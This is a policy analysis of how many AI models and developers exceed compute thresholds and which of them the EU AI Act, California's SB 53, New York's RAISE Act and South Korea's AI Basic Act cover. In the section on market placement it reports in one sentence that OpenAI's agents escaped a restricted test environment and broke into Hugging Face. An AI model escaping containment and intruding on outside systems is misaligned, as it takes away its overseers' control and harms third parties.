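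In Epoch's broader data, the number of models known or suspected to be above 10^23 FLOP rose from at least 324 in May 2025 to 521 in late November 2026. If the number above 10^25 had grown in proportion, it would now be about 53. The true number is probably higher, because new models tend to be larger than old ones. It could well be close to 77, and nothing in the public data contradicts the forecast.

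Future versions of the notable list may undercount models near this threshold. One way for a model to qualify for Epoch AI's list is to cost at least 1% as much as the most expensive model. Cost is roughly proportional to compute, so once the largest run passes 10^27 FLOP, a model with 10^25 FLOP will fall below that minimum and have to qualify another way. Both forecasts used data collected under looser criteria, so a later count could fall below them just because the criteria changed.

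Public estimates put far fewer models above 10^26 FLOP than the forecasts do. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had two, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, and the estimate for Opus 4 was speculative. Adding Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra brings the total to four. If xAI built Grok 4 on the same pre-training run as Grok-3, Epoch's rule would count them as one model.

Many leading models have no compute estimate, so the true number of models above the threshold is higher than the public count. These models are also easy to overlook because Epoch AI's interactive charts show only models with an estimate. Until recently, it was reasonable to suppose that most of the leading models released in 2026 had passed 10^26 FLOP. In early 2025, Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger (Mollick, quoted in Willison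 2025).

Anthropic's latest disclosure makes that assumption doubtful. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December 2026, charts how well the company's models predict text after pre-training. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic also stated in the release that its frontier models have mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, many considerably less, and later clarified that this includes post-training. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about training compute on the same forum, pointed out in a reply that the statement covers most, but not all, of the Claude models released in 2026. Nesov thinks the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Claude Opus 5.5, could still be above 10^26 FLOP.

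The disclosure also shows how unreliable outside guesses can be. Nesov had thought the Claude Opus 4 series used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and now believes versions 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below 10^26. If so, the earlier forum guess of 2 to 5 × 10^26 for Opus 4.5 was also too high, and Epoch's speculative estimate for the original Opus 4 looks doubtful. The guesses differ even more for the largest models. Nesov's earlier post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* suggested 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a model that was probably Claude Mythos 5. In the December reply, Nesov used 3 × 10^26 as a possible figure for Claude Fable 5.

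Counting releases can also overstate the number of large training runs. Nesov believes that OpenAI and Anthropic both continue pre-training existing models and release improved versions along the way. If so, several numbered releases may come from one long run, which Epoch would probably count once. A company that releases five large models in a year may have trained only one or two.

The missing estimates therefore make it impossible to be certain, but the evidence suggests that both forecasts for 10^26 FLOP were too high for 2026. Kumar and Manning's forecast of 24 would be right only if about 20 more models above 10^26 FLOP had no public estimates. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, the developers Epoch considers best resourced, would need to have trained an average of four each, unless other companies trained some of them. That is possible for OpenAI and Google, since neither has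 said how much compute most of its recent models used. Four more models from Anthropic would be hard to reconcile with the disclosure, and xAI already has two of the four known models.

Earlier predictions about this threshold were also premature. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues expected the largest models to pass 10^26 FLOP that year if training compute kept growing fourfold a year. The first known model to do so came out in February 2025. One reason for the later shortfall may be that developers found ways to improve their models with less compute. Transformer reported that leading companies were investing heavily in more efficient algorithms, and Nesov guesses that advances available in 2026 make each unit of pre-training compute about three times as effective.

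Even if a forecast is too high for one year, a regulator may face the predicted number of models months later. If there are 15 models above 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2027 instead of the 30 Epoch forecast, and the total rises with the square of time, the real count is about seven months behind the forecast. If there are 10, as in the conservative scenario, it is about ten months behind. The count would stay low for longer only if the largest runs stopped growing or if developers kept most of their new models below the threshold, as Anthropic seems to have done in 2026.

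## From models to developers: how many organisations train at each scale

Both forecasts count models, but far fewer organisations train them. The 33 models above 10^25 FLOP on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list came from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33.

### The 12 developers above 10^25 FLOP

The table sorts the list by developer and gives the highest compute estimate for any of that developer's models.

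| Developer | Country | Models above 10^25 | Largest model with an estimate | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | 8 | GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 |
| Google | US | 6 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| Anthropic | US | 5 | Claude Opus 4 (speculative) | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| xAI | US | 2 | Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| Meta | US | 2 | Llama 4 Behemoth | 5.2 × 10^25 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | China | 2 | GLM-4-Plus | 3.6 × 10^25 |
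| Mistral | France | 2 | Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Inflection | US | 2 | Inflection-2 and 2.5 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| ByteDance | China | 1 | Doubao-pro | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Nvidia | US | 1 | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Huawei | China | 1 | Pangu Ultra | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Aramco | Saudi Arabia | 1 | Metabrain | 1.1 × 10^25 |

Speculative entries affect the number of developers less than the number of models. All ten belong to OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and each of those companies has at least two better-documented models above the threshold, so removing the ten leaves 23 models but still 12 developers. Inflection, Nvidia, Huawei and Aramco are less certain because none of them has a model above 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If Epoch had overestimated their compute by a factor of two, only eight developers would remain.

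Epoch may also have missed some developers. It reviewed every recent release from seven companies that it knew had enough hardware, including Microsoft, which has no model on the list. It looked for lesser-known developers mainly through leaderboards and download counts, so it could have overlooked a company whose large model performed poorly or stayed in-house. The 22 models that Epoch could not rule out include Kling, a video model from the Chinese company Kuaishou, which would be the thirteenth developer if Kling were added to the list. They also include Seedance, but its developer, ByteDance, is already on the list.

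The number of developers falls quickly as the threshold rises. Eight had a model above 2 × 10^25 FLOP, six had one at 3 × 10^25 or more, and five had one at 5 × 10^25 or more. Only two, xAI and Anthropic, had one at 10^26 FLOP, and Anthropic's inclusion depended on the speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4.

### Why developers grow more slowly than models

Sorting the same list by announcement date shows how the two counts moved apart.

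| Date | Models so far | Developers so far | Models per developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 4 | 3 | 1.3 |
| End of 2024 | 21 | 11 | 1.9 |
| Mid-2025 | 33 | 12 | 2.8 |

Eight developers passed 10^25 FLOP for the first time in 2024. In the first half of 2025, developers announced 12 more models above the threshold, but Huawei was the only newcomer. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic announced three each. Each developer is counted only once, so its later models don't add to the number of developers.

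Some developers also drop out. Inflection did in March 2024, when Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff. Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth while still training it but never released it. Mergers also reduce the number of developers. SpaceX acquired xAI, now called SpaceXAI, and in 2026 bought the coding company Cursor, whose team now develops models with SpaceXAI's team.

Neither running total can fall, because Inflection stays on the list even if it never trains another large model. The number of active developers can fall, and only six of the 12 announced a model above 10^25 FLOP in the first half of 2025. Six months is too short to conclude that the others have stopped training models this large, but a regulator deciding whom to visit this year should count developers with recent runs rather than all those that have ever passed the threshold.

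In May 2025, Epoch AI named forecasting the number of developers as a priority for future work. Nobody appears to have published such a forecast since. The list itself allows a rough one, if the number of developers, D, grows as a power of the number of models, N:

D = 12 × (N / 33)^β

From the end of 2023 to mid-2025, the number of models increased about eightfold and the number of developers fourfold, which gives β = 0.66. Using only the last six months gives 0.19. With these two values of β, Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 77 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026 would mean 14 to 21 developers, and their median of 165 models by the end of 2028 would mean 16 to 35. Three data points are too few for a more precise estimate, but even under the high estimate, developers would grow much more slowly than models.

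### Who has crossed the thresholds by late 2026

No newer public list of developers seems to exist, so an update has to start from the 12 and add likely newcomers, most of which are Chinese. In mid-July 2026, models from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai took six of the top ten places on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, according to Fortune (2026). *The Dark Pool*, from the newsletter China AI Dispatch, counts nine Chinese companies, including Alibaba, that released models at or near the frontier in April 2026.

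Popularity and good benchmark scores do not show that a model took more than 10^25 FLOP, though. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on about 15 trillion tokens, starting from its earlier Kimi K2, as Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up* reports. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion of them for each token, so the 6ND formula gives:

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP

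Adding a similar amount for Kimi K2's own pre-training brings the total to about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, so one of the best-known Chinese models of 2026 was probably below the EU's threshold.

It is unclear whether DeepSeek's V4 crossed the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to China AI Dispatch. If it used the same fraction of them per token as Kimi K2, and DeepSeek trained it on 30 trillion tokens, pre-training would have taken about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Post-training on the scale of DeepSeek's R1 would bring the total above the threshold. Alibaba was already close in 2024, when Qwen2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP. If Alibaba trained a model with more than 46 billion active parameters on 36 trillion tokens, the number it used for Qwen3, that model would exceed 10^25 FLOP.

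Meituan, a food delivery company, is a less obvious candidate. In June 2026 it disclosed that it had trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on roughly 50,000 Chinese-made chips, according to Tech Buzz China Insider. Over 100 days, those chips would reach 10^25 FLOP if each ran at 6% of the speed Meta got from an H100, and 10^26 FLOP at 58%. Without the length of the run, the chip count shows only how much compute Meituan could have used.

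Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Tencent, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Meituan may also have crossed 10^25 FLOP. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, bring the number of possible additions to nine. If Epoch's estimates are right, the total above 10^25 FLOP in late 2026 is at least 12, and it would be 21 if all nine had crossed. That is close to the range from the formula, although a few unknown developers could push the total higher.

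At 10^26 FLOP the evidence is thinner.

| Developer | Evidence of a run above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|
| xAI | Estimates for Grok-3 and Grok 4 |
| OpenAI | Estimate of nearly 10^27 for GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic | Its statement that most of its frontier models stayed at or below 10^26, which suggests that some did not |
| Google | No estimate, but about as much compute as OpenAI |
| Meta | No estimate, but enough compute for many such runs |
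| Chinese developers | No estimates, though some report enough chips |

Two developers have a model with a published training compute estimate above 10^26 FLOP. There were also two in mid-2025, but OpenAI has since replaced Anthropic on the list. Four is a better guess for the actual number, since Anthropic and Google have probably trained models above that level too. Meta and one or two Chinese companies could bring the total to six or seven.

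### How much compute the leading developers use

Estimates of computing capacity help where estimates for individual models are missing. Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match the computing speed of a mixed stock of chips. The table also shows each median divided by the roughly 29,000 H100s needed for a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP.

| Developer | Median, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Simultaneous 10^26 runs, if it used every chip |
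|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 60 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 54 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 41 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 34 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 21 |

The estimates differ in quality, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, and Epoch converted that into chips using Nvidia's sales. A separate calculation based on OpenAI's cloud spending gives nearly the same result, 1.64 million. The figure for Anthropic rests mainly on a memo to OpenAI's investors, in which OpenAI estimated its competitor's power capacity. For Google DeepMind and Meta, Epoch judged that about half of the parent company's computing goes to the AI lab, with a plausible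 range of roughly a third to two-thirds for Google and a third to four-fifths for Meta.

The five developers' medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, but new chips take months to install. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million were running and the five developers used 38% of them. If it takes two quarters, only 12 million were running and the five developers used just over half. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that their share was probably under half. Likely users of the rest include smaller language-model developers, companies that run open models, and developers of AI for video, biology and robotics.

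All five grew quickly in 2025, from a threefold increase at SpaceXAI to nearly sixfold at Anthropic. Growth has continued in 2026:

- **OpenAI** planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Outside forecasts cited by Epoch AI give both OpenAI and Anthropic 5–6 gigawatts by the end of the year. Epoch thinks this would mean roughly four times as much computing power as a year earlier, or about 7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI.
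- **Anthropic** paid almost $10 billion for computing and related infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. In May it agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 280,000 H100-equivalents.
- **SpaceXAI** still had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026 after that deal. SpaceX then agreed to rent out another 280,000 or so to Google from October.

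No comparable public figures exist for individual Chinese developers. Together, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That is about a million H100-equivalents, fewer than Anthropic used. The figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

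### The chips needed to reach a threshold

The number of chips a developer needs is the threshold divided by what one chip can do during the run:

chips = threshold / (peak speed × utilisation × seconds)

An H100 has a peak speed of about 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. Utilisation is the share of that speed the developer achieves, and Epoch AI uses a range of 20–60% for large runs. At 40% utilisation, one chip completes about 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days.

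| Threshold (FLOP) | H100s at 40% utilisation | H100s at 60% to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 1,900–5,800 |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 19,000–58,000 |
| 10^27 | 292,000 | 195,000–585,000 |

A developer with fewer chips can train for longer. About 11,000 H100s would reach 10^26 FLOP in nine months. At the chip prices in Epoch's forecast, buying 2,900 H100s costs roughly $70–140 million, and buying 29,000 costs $0.7–1.4 billion. Most developers rent chips instead.

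According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), only a handful of companies can carry out frontier training runs, and each manages one or two a year. This still roughly holds at 10^27 FLOP, which takes about 292,000 H100s. The five developers in Epoch's data had that many at the end of 2025, and few others could have. Many more organisations have enough chips for a run at 10^26 FLOP, and more still at 10^25.

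### How many organisations have enough chips

Lists of chip clusters give a minimum for the number of organisations able to train at each scale. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), from an investment firm, tracks about 461,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Four owners have more than 29,000 each: xAI with 200,000, Tesla with about 66,000, Meta with 49,152 and the cloud company CoreWeave with 42,000. Another cloud company, Voltage Park, and Germany's public JUPITER supercomputer have about 24,000 each, so either could reach 10^26 FLOP in about four months. The other tracked systems have about 56,000 chips in total, enough for at most 19 clusters of 2,900.

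That list covers only a small part of the world's chips. It shows Meta with 49,152 chips, although Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*, a larger database, covered over 500 systems but only an estimated 10–20% of global capacity in March 2025. Epoch no longer maintains it.

Ownership data are more complete but group many organisations together. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. With xAI, Tesla and CoreWeave, that makes eight named owners with more than 29,000 chips each, which is also far more than 2,900. Epoch puts all Chinese buyers into one category, so its data do not show how many Chinese companies have enough chips. At least one Chinese site probably has enough. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity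 of SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, Horinger has nearly 80,000.

Zipf's law gives a rough estimate of the rest. It implies that the second-largest user has half as much compute as the largest, the third-largest a third as much, and so on. If OpenAI is the largest, with 1.74 million H100-equivalents, about 60 organisations would have at least 29,000 and about 600 would have at least 2,900. Those 600 would use 12 million in total, which matches the lower estimate of the world's operating compute. The rule gives the five largest users 4.0 million instead of 6.1 million, so these numbers are only orders of magnitude. Both counts are still far above the 12 to 21 developers that have probably trained a model above 10^25 FLOP and the four or so above 10^26.

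### Why so few of them train large models

Many organisations with enough chips to train a large general-purpose model do not want to train one. Oracle and CoreWeave rent out their chips. Google said about half of its machine-learning computing went to its cloud business in 2025. Meta uses perhaps half of its AI chips to choose posts and advertisements for its social networks, work that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes as probably very lucrative.

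A company can also build on a capable model from another developer without paying for its pre-training. Fortune reports that Cursor based its coding model Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi, and that Airbnb used Alibaba's Qwen for customer service.

The leading developers use only a fraction of their chips for final training runs, because they need many of the others for experiments and serving customers. Meta trained Behemoth on 32,000 H100s, although it had a cluster of 100,000. At 40% utilisation, the whole cluster could have completed about 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, over six times Behemoth's estimated compute. Epoch estimates that each of the five leading developers had at least 200,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, about seven times the number needed to complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 100 days at that utilisation. Six months later, Epoch could identify models of that size from only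 two of them.

This unused potential means the number of developers could rise quickly if large runs became more worthwhile. Reflection AI, a start-up, has agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for computing, according to Epoch AI. If it pays the same rate as Google pays SpaceX, it will get about 46,000 H100-equivalents, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in a little over two months.

The growing dominance of OpenAI and Anthropic would not close this route. Epoch AI illustrates their growth with an example in which the two companies start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. After two and a half years they would hold about 40%, but everyone else's compute would have grown more than elevenfold.

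## Which developers the laws in force cover

Between 12 and 21 developers have probably trained a model above 10^25 FLOP, and about four have trained one above 10^26. No law covers exactly those groups, so a list of large models is a poor guide to how many developers have legal duties. Duties under the EU's AI Act depend on whether a company has put its model on the European market, and some of California's depend on the company's revenue. Lawmakers and regulators also treat narrow models, older models and adaptations of someone else's model differently.

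### The EU's two tiers

The AI Act has a lower tier for all "general-purpose" models, which can perform many different tasks, and an upper tier for those with "systemic risk".

The Act does not define the lower tier by compute, but in its guidelines the European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 FLOP and the model can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. By the 6ND estimate, a model with one billion parameters exceeds that threshold after about 17 trillion training tokens. The Commission first proposed a lower threshold, but raised it because its examples below 10^23 FLOP came from academic groups and non-profits that had built the models purely for research.

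The 10^23 FLOP threshold is only an indication. The guidelines describe several models trained with 10^24 FLOP that would fall outside the tier because they do one narrow job, such as transcribing speech, sharpening images, playing chess or modelling the weather. A model below the threshold can still qualify if it is unusually versatile. Epoch AI's count of 521 models known or suspected to be above 10^23 FLOP includes specialised models, so it overstates the number in this tier.

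Providers in the lower tier must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that providers of free and open-source models can be exempt from the documentation duties if they publish the parameters and do not charge for the models. The law still covers these providers, because they must adopt the copyright policy and publish the training summary.

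The upper tier covers models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs in this tier. Providers of upper-tier models must also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Open-source models get no exemption in this tier.

### Notification, rebuttal and designation

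When a provider notifies the European Commission that a model has crossed or will cross 10^25 FLOP, it gives the estimated compute to two significant figures and explains how it calculated the estimate. These notices would fill many of the gaps in the public data, but providers file them through a platform that the Commission keeps confidential.

A provider can argue in the same notice that its model does not belong in the upper tier. This argument should get easier to make every year, because the legal definition of that tier rises with the frontier while the compute threshold stays fixed. A model trained with just over 10^25 FLOP used about 1% of the compute estimated for GPT-6 Astra. The European Commission considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, along with benchmark results and other factors that affect its capabilities. It does not accept safeguards as a reason to exclude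 a model.

Rebuttal saves the provider more work than it saves the regulator, because the Commission has to assess each case. The provider's duties continue until the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the provider leaves the tier, but it must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists the number of users, scalability and access to tools among the criteria for designation. The Commission adds that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for models that power AI agents. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, at an estimated 6 × 10^24 FLOP, could enter the systemic-risk tier only through designation. The provider of a designated model can ask for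 a reassessment after six months.

### Companies that modify another developer's model

According to the European Commission, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Even then, it has to document only its changes and new training data. It must also notify the Commission if the original model has high-impact capabilities.

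Few companies will reach that level. A third of Llama 3.1 405B's training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost around $9 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices. For Kimi K2.5, the threshold would be about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, or $1.4 million. Fine-tuning usually takes far less compute than that, so most of the 709 or more fine-tuned models in Epoch AI's database would create no new provider.

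DeepSeek's R1 comes closer. Post-training took 20% of its compute, which is 25% of the compute used before it. Another company that did the same post-training on DeepSeek's model would still have been below the one-third threshold. More modifiers could cross that threshold as reinforcement learning takes a larger share of training.

The one-third rule does not apply when a company does further work on its own model, and the result still counts as the same model. If OpenAI and Anthropic release several numbered versions from one long training run, as Nesov believes, the Commission might count them as one model even if a public list counts four or five.

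### Market placement, internal use and older models

A model reaches the EU market as soon as people there can use it through an app, a download or a programming interface, whether or not they pay and wherever the company is based. Meta therefore has no duties under the AI Act for Llama 4 Behemoth, which it has not released, even though the model is on Epoch AI's list.

Outsiders cannot always tell which models are on the European market. After the security incidents of summer 2026, journalists asked the Commission which versions were available in the EU. It declined to comment, according to a report by the German outlet heise cited in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

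The European Commission also treats a model used only internally as placed on the market if it is part of a process essential to providing a product or service to others, or if its use affects people's rights in the EU. A company that did not release its best model but used it to run customer service could therefore be covered.

It is less clear whether the Act covers research and testing before release. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Yet the Commission's guidelines treat a model's lifecycle as beginning with the large pre-training run, and a provider may have to notify the Commission before training ends. These provisions are consistent if the company plans to release the model, but if it has no such plan, the Act may not apply at all.

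In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises New York Times reporting that it was unclear whether the EU AI Act covered the breach, because the Act generally exempts testing before release.

Release dates matter even more for the current number. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act. Epoch AI compiled its list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP before the 2025 cut-off, so the extra two years apply to every released model on it. They also apply to Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, but not to GPT-5, which OpenAI released five days after the cut-off. Of the four models with public estimates above 10^26 FLOP, only GPT-6 Astra is recent enough for the full duties to apply now.

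A provider might extend this delay by updating an old model instead of training a new one. Under the Commission's broad definition, the updated version could still count as the same model the provider placed on the market before August 2025.

### How many providers the EU covers

The European Commission does not seem to have published a count of notified models or providers. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the upper tier only as a "small number of providers". The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to business confidentiality (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 52*), but no such list seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

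The European Commission began enforcing the AI Act's obligations for model providers on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand information, evaluate models, require safeguards, have a model withdrawn or recalled, and fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, published by the Commission, notes that most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models had already signed the voluntary code of practice, but does not give their number.

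The AI Office's first formal requests for information give some indication of how many providers the law covers. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent them on 24 August, with extra questions for systemic-risk providers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 AI companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. The Commission wrote to those that had not published their training-data summary or had ignored informal questions. Companies that had published the summary and answered the questions would not be among them, so the lower tier probably has well over 30 providers.

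An upper estimate has to come from the model data. If the developers of the 521 models in Epoch AI's database made about 2.8 models each, as developers of the largest models had in mid-2025, there would be nearly 190 developers. Fewer than that may be covered, since some of the models are too specialised or have never reached Europe. But small developers may make fewer models each, and the database misses many small models, both of which would raise the count. The lower tier could plausibly have 40 to 200 providers.

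The upper tier is much smaller. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a May 2026 memo for the American think tank Third Way, named seven current frontier models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. All seven came out after the EU's cut-off. The first five companies have so much computing capacity that their newest models very likely took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, but it is unclear whether Mistral's and DeepSeek's did.

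Adding every other candidate from the previous section except Inflection, which has stopped competing at this scale, brings the count to about 20. The range of five to 20 is wide mainly because nobody outside the Commission knows which Chinese developers have crossed the threshold and offer the resulting models in Europe.

### Whether to update the EU threshold

The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, without reopening the whole AI Act. The guidelines mention better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to adjust it. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

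The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the compute threshold as "currently under review". The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a package called the AI Omnibus, which postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The summary in the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions no change to the compute thresholds.

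The case for raising the threshold rests on the Act's own definition. The upper tier is for models that match the most advanced ones, and a model a hundred times smaller than the largest usually doesn't. If the threshold stays where it is, providers must rebut the presumption one model at a time. Uuk, citing the New York Times, puts the AI Office's safety unit at only about 40 people, and reviewing each weak case takes their time away from stronger ones.

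A higher threshold also has drawbacks. Companies have built their compliance plans around 10^25, and Bertuzzi describes the problem as adapting to technology while keeping the law predictable. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would cut the upper tier from between five and 20 providers to roughly four to seven. Judging by Anthropic's disclosure, it would also remove the presumption for most of the company's frontier models. The Commission could designate the important ones individually, but it would have to make the case for each model.

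The release-date rule gives the Commission a practical deadline for updating the threshold, because models released before August 2025 lose their extra time on 2 August 2027. If the threshold has not changed by then, any of the 33 models on Epoch's list that is still available in Europe will enter full supervision, though most will be far behind the frontier. The Commission could spare itself and providers a lot of work on old models by updating the threshold before that date. A later update would release providers from duties they had only just started to meet.

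### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

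All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, and assess catastrophic risks, including those from using their models internally.

Starting a large training run is enough to make a company a frontier developer in California, whereas the EU's duties depend on a model being placed on the European market. The difference is smaller in practice. 虎嗅网's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, notes that the main disclosure duties in American state laws still begin when a company deploys a model. Old models matter more in California, where xAI qualifies as a frontier developer because it trained Grok-3. xAI has no EU duties for that model until August 2027.

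So far the revenue test excludes almost no developers. The four companies that have probably passed 10^26 FLOP are OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, and all four have more than $500 million in revenue. xAI exceeds that easily once SpaceX's revenue is included. Meta would also meet both tests if it has trained a model that large.

The revenue test will matter when less wealthy companies reach this scale. If the start-up Reflection AI used its rented chips for a 10^26 FLOP run before its revenue passed $500 million, it would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but it would not need a safety framework. Its rent is $150 million a month, so a company can spend over a billion dollars a year on AI and remain outside the strictest tier.

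With a lower compute threshold, the same revenue test would cover nine of the 12 developers on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, because Mistral, Z.ai and Inflection probably had less than $500 million in revenue in 2025. Aramco would be covered because of its oil business, although its only model on the list was barely above 10^25 FLOP. A revenue test protects small companies from heavy costs, but revenue is a weak guide to how capable a company's models are.

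California and New York also lack the EU's explicit power to designate models below the threshold, as Sexton notes. Sexton's seven frontier models include Claude Opus 4.7, which Nesov believes Anthropic trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. If so, one of the most advanced models of spring 2026 was not a frontier model under Californian law. Anthropic would then be covered only if it has trained, or started to train, another model with more than 10^26 FLOP. SB 53 also has no equivalent of the EU's one-third rule, so it is less clear when a company that adapts another developer's model becomes a frontier developer.

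New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature originally based coverage partly on how much a developer spent on compute, but amendments brought the act close to California's SB 53, with the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. It should therefore cover almost the same companies, and a developer that already complies in California will have few new categories to check.

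The federal government had no comparable law when Sexton wrote in May 2026, and a 2024 proposal to make developers report large training runs never took effect. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Congress could override both states' laws, and Sexton wants it to adopt a single national standard that, like the EU's, lets officials designate models by capability.

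### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, and its enforcement decree also sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute. Operators must identify and reduce risks throughout an AI system's life if the system exceeds that threshold, uses the most advanced technology, and could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. The law can apply to foreign companies with users in South Korea, so it reaches at most the same handful of developers as California's.

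### The laws compared

The numbers below are estimates for December 2026, based on the developer counts in the previous section. None is an official figure.

| Law and tier | Compute trigger | What brings a developer in | Main limits | Developers covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose | 10^23 FLOP (indication) | A versatile model on the EU market | Fewer duties for open-source models; older models have until August 2027 | Roughly 40–200 |
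| EU, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP (presumption), or designation | A model on the EU market that is among the most advanced | Provider can rebut; older models have until August 2027 | About 5–20 |
| California, frontier developer | 10^26 operations | Training such a model, or starting to | No designation below the threshold | About 4, possibly 7 |
| California, large frontier developer | 10^26 operations | The same, plus revenue above $500 million | Smaller companies have only the basic duties | About 4, possibly 7 |
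| New York, from January 2027 | 10^26 operations | Close to California's rules | $500 million revenue test; no designation below the threshold | About 4, possibly 7 |
| South Korea | 10^26 FLOP | An advanced system with serious potential effects | All conditions must apply | At most 4–7 |

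## What it costs to cover more of the distribution

A law that covers only four developers may miss a dangerous model from a fifth, but covering 200 takes more work from the regulator and the companies, and most of the models it adds are far smaller than the leading ones. Whether the extra coverage is worth the work depends on how training runs are distributed by size, and on how much of the work is done once per developer rather than repeated for every model.

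### Three ways to measure coverage

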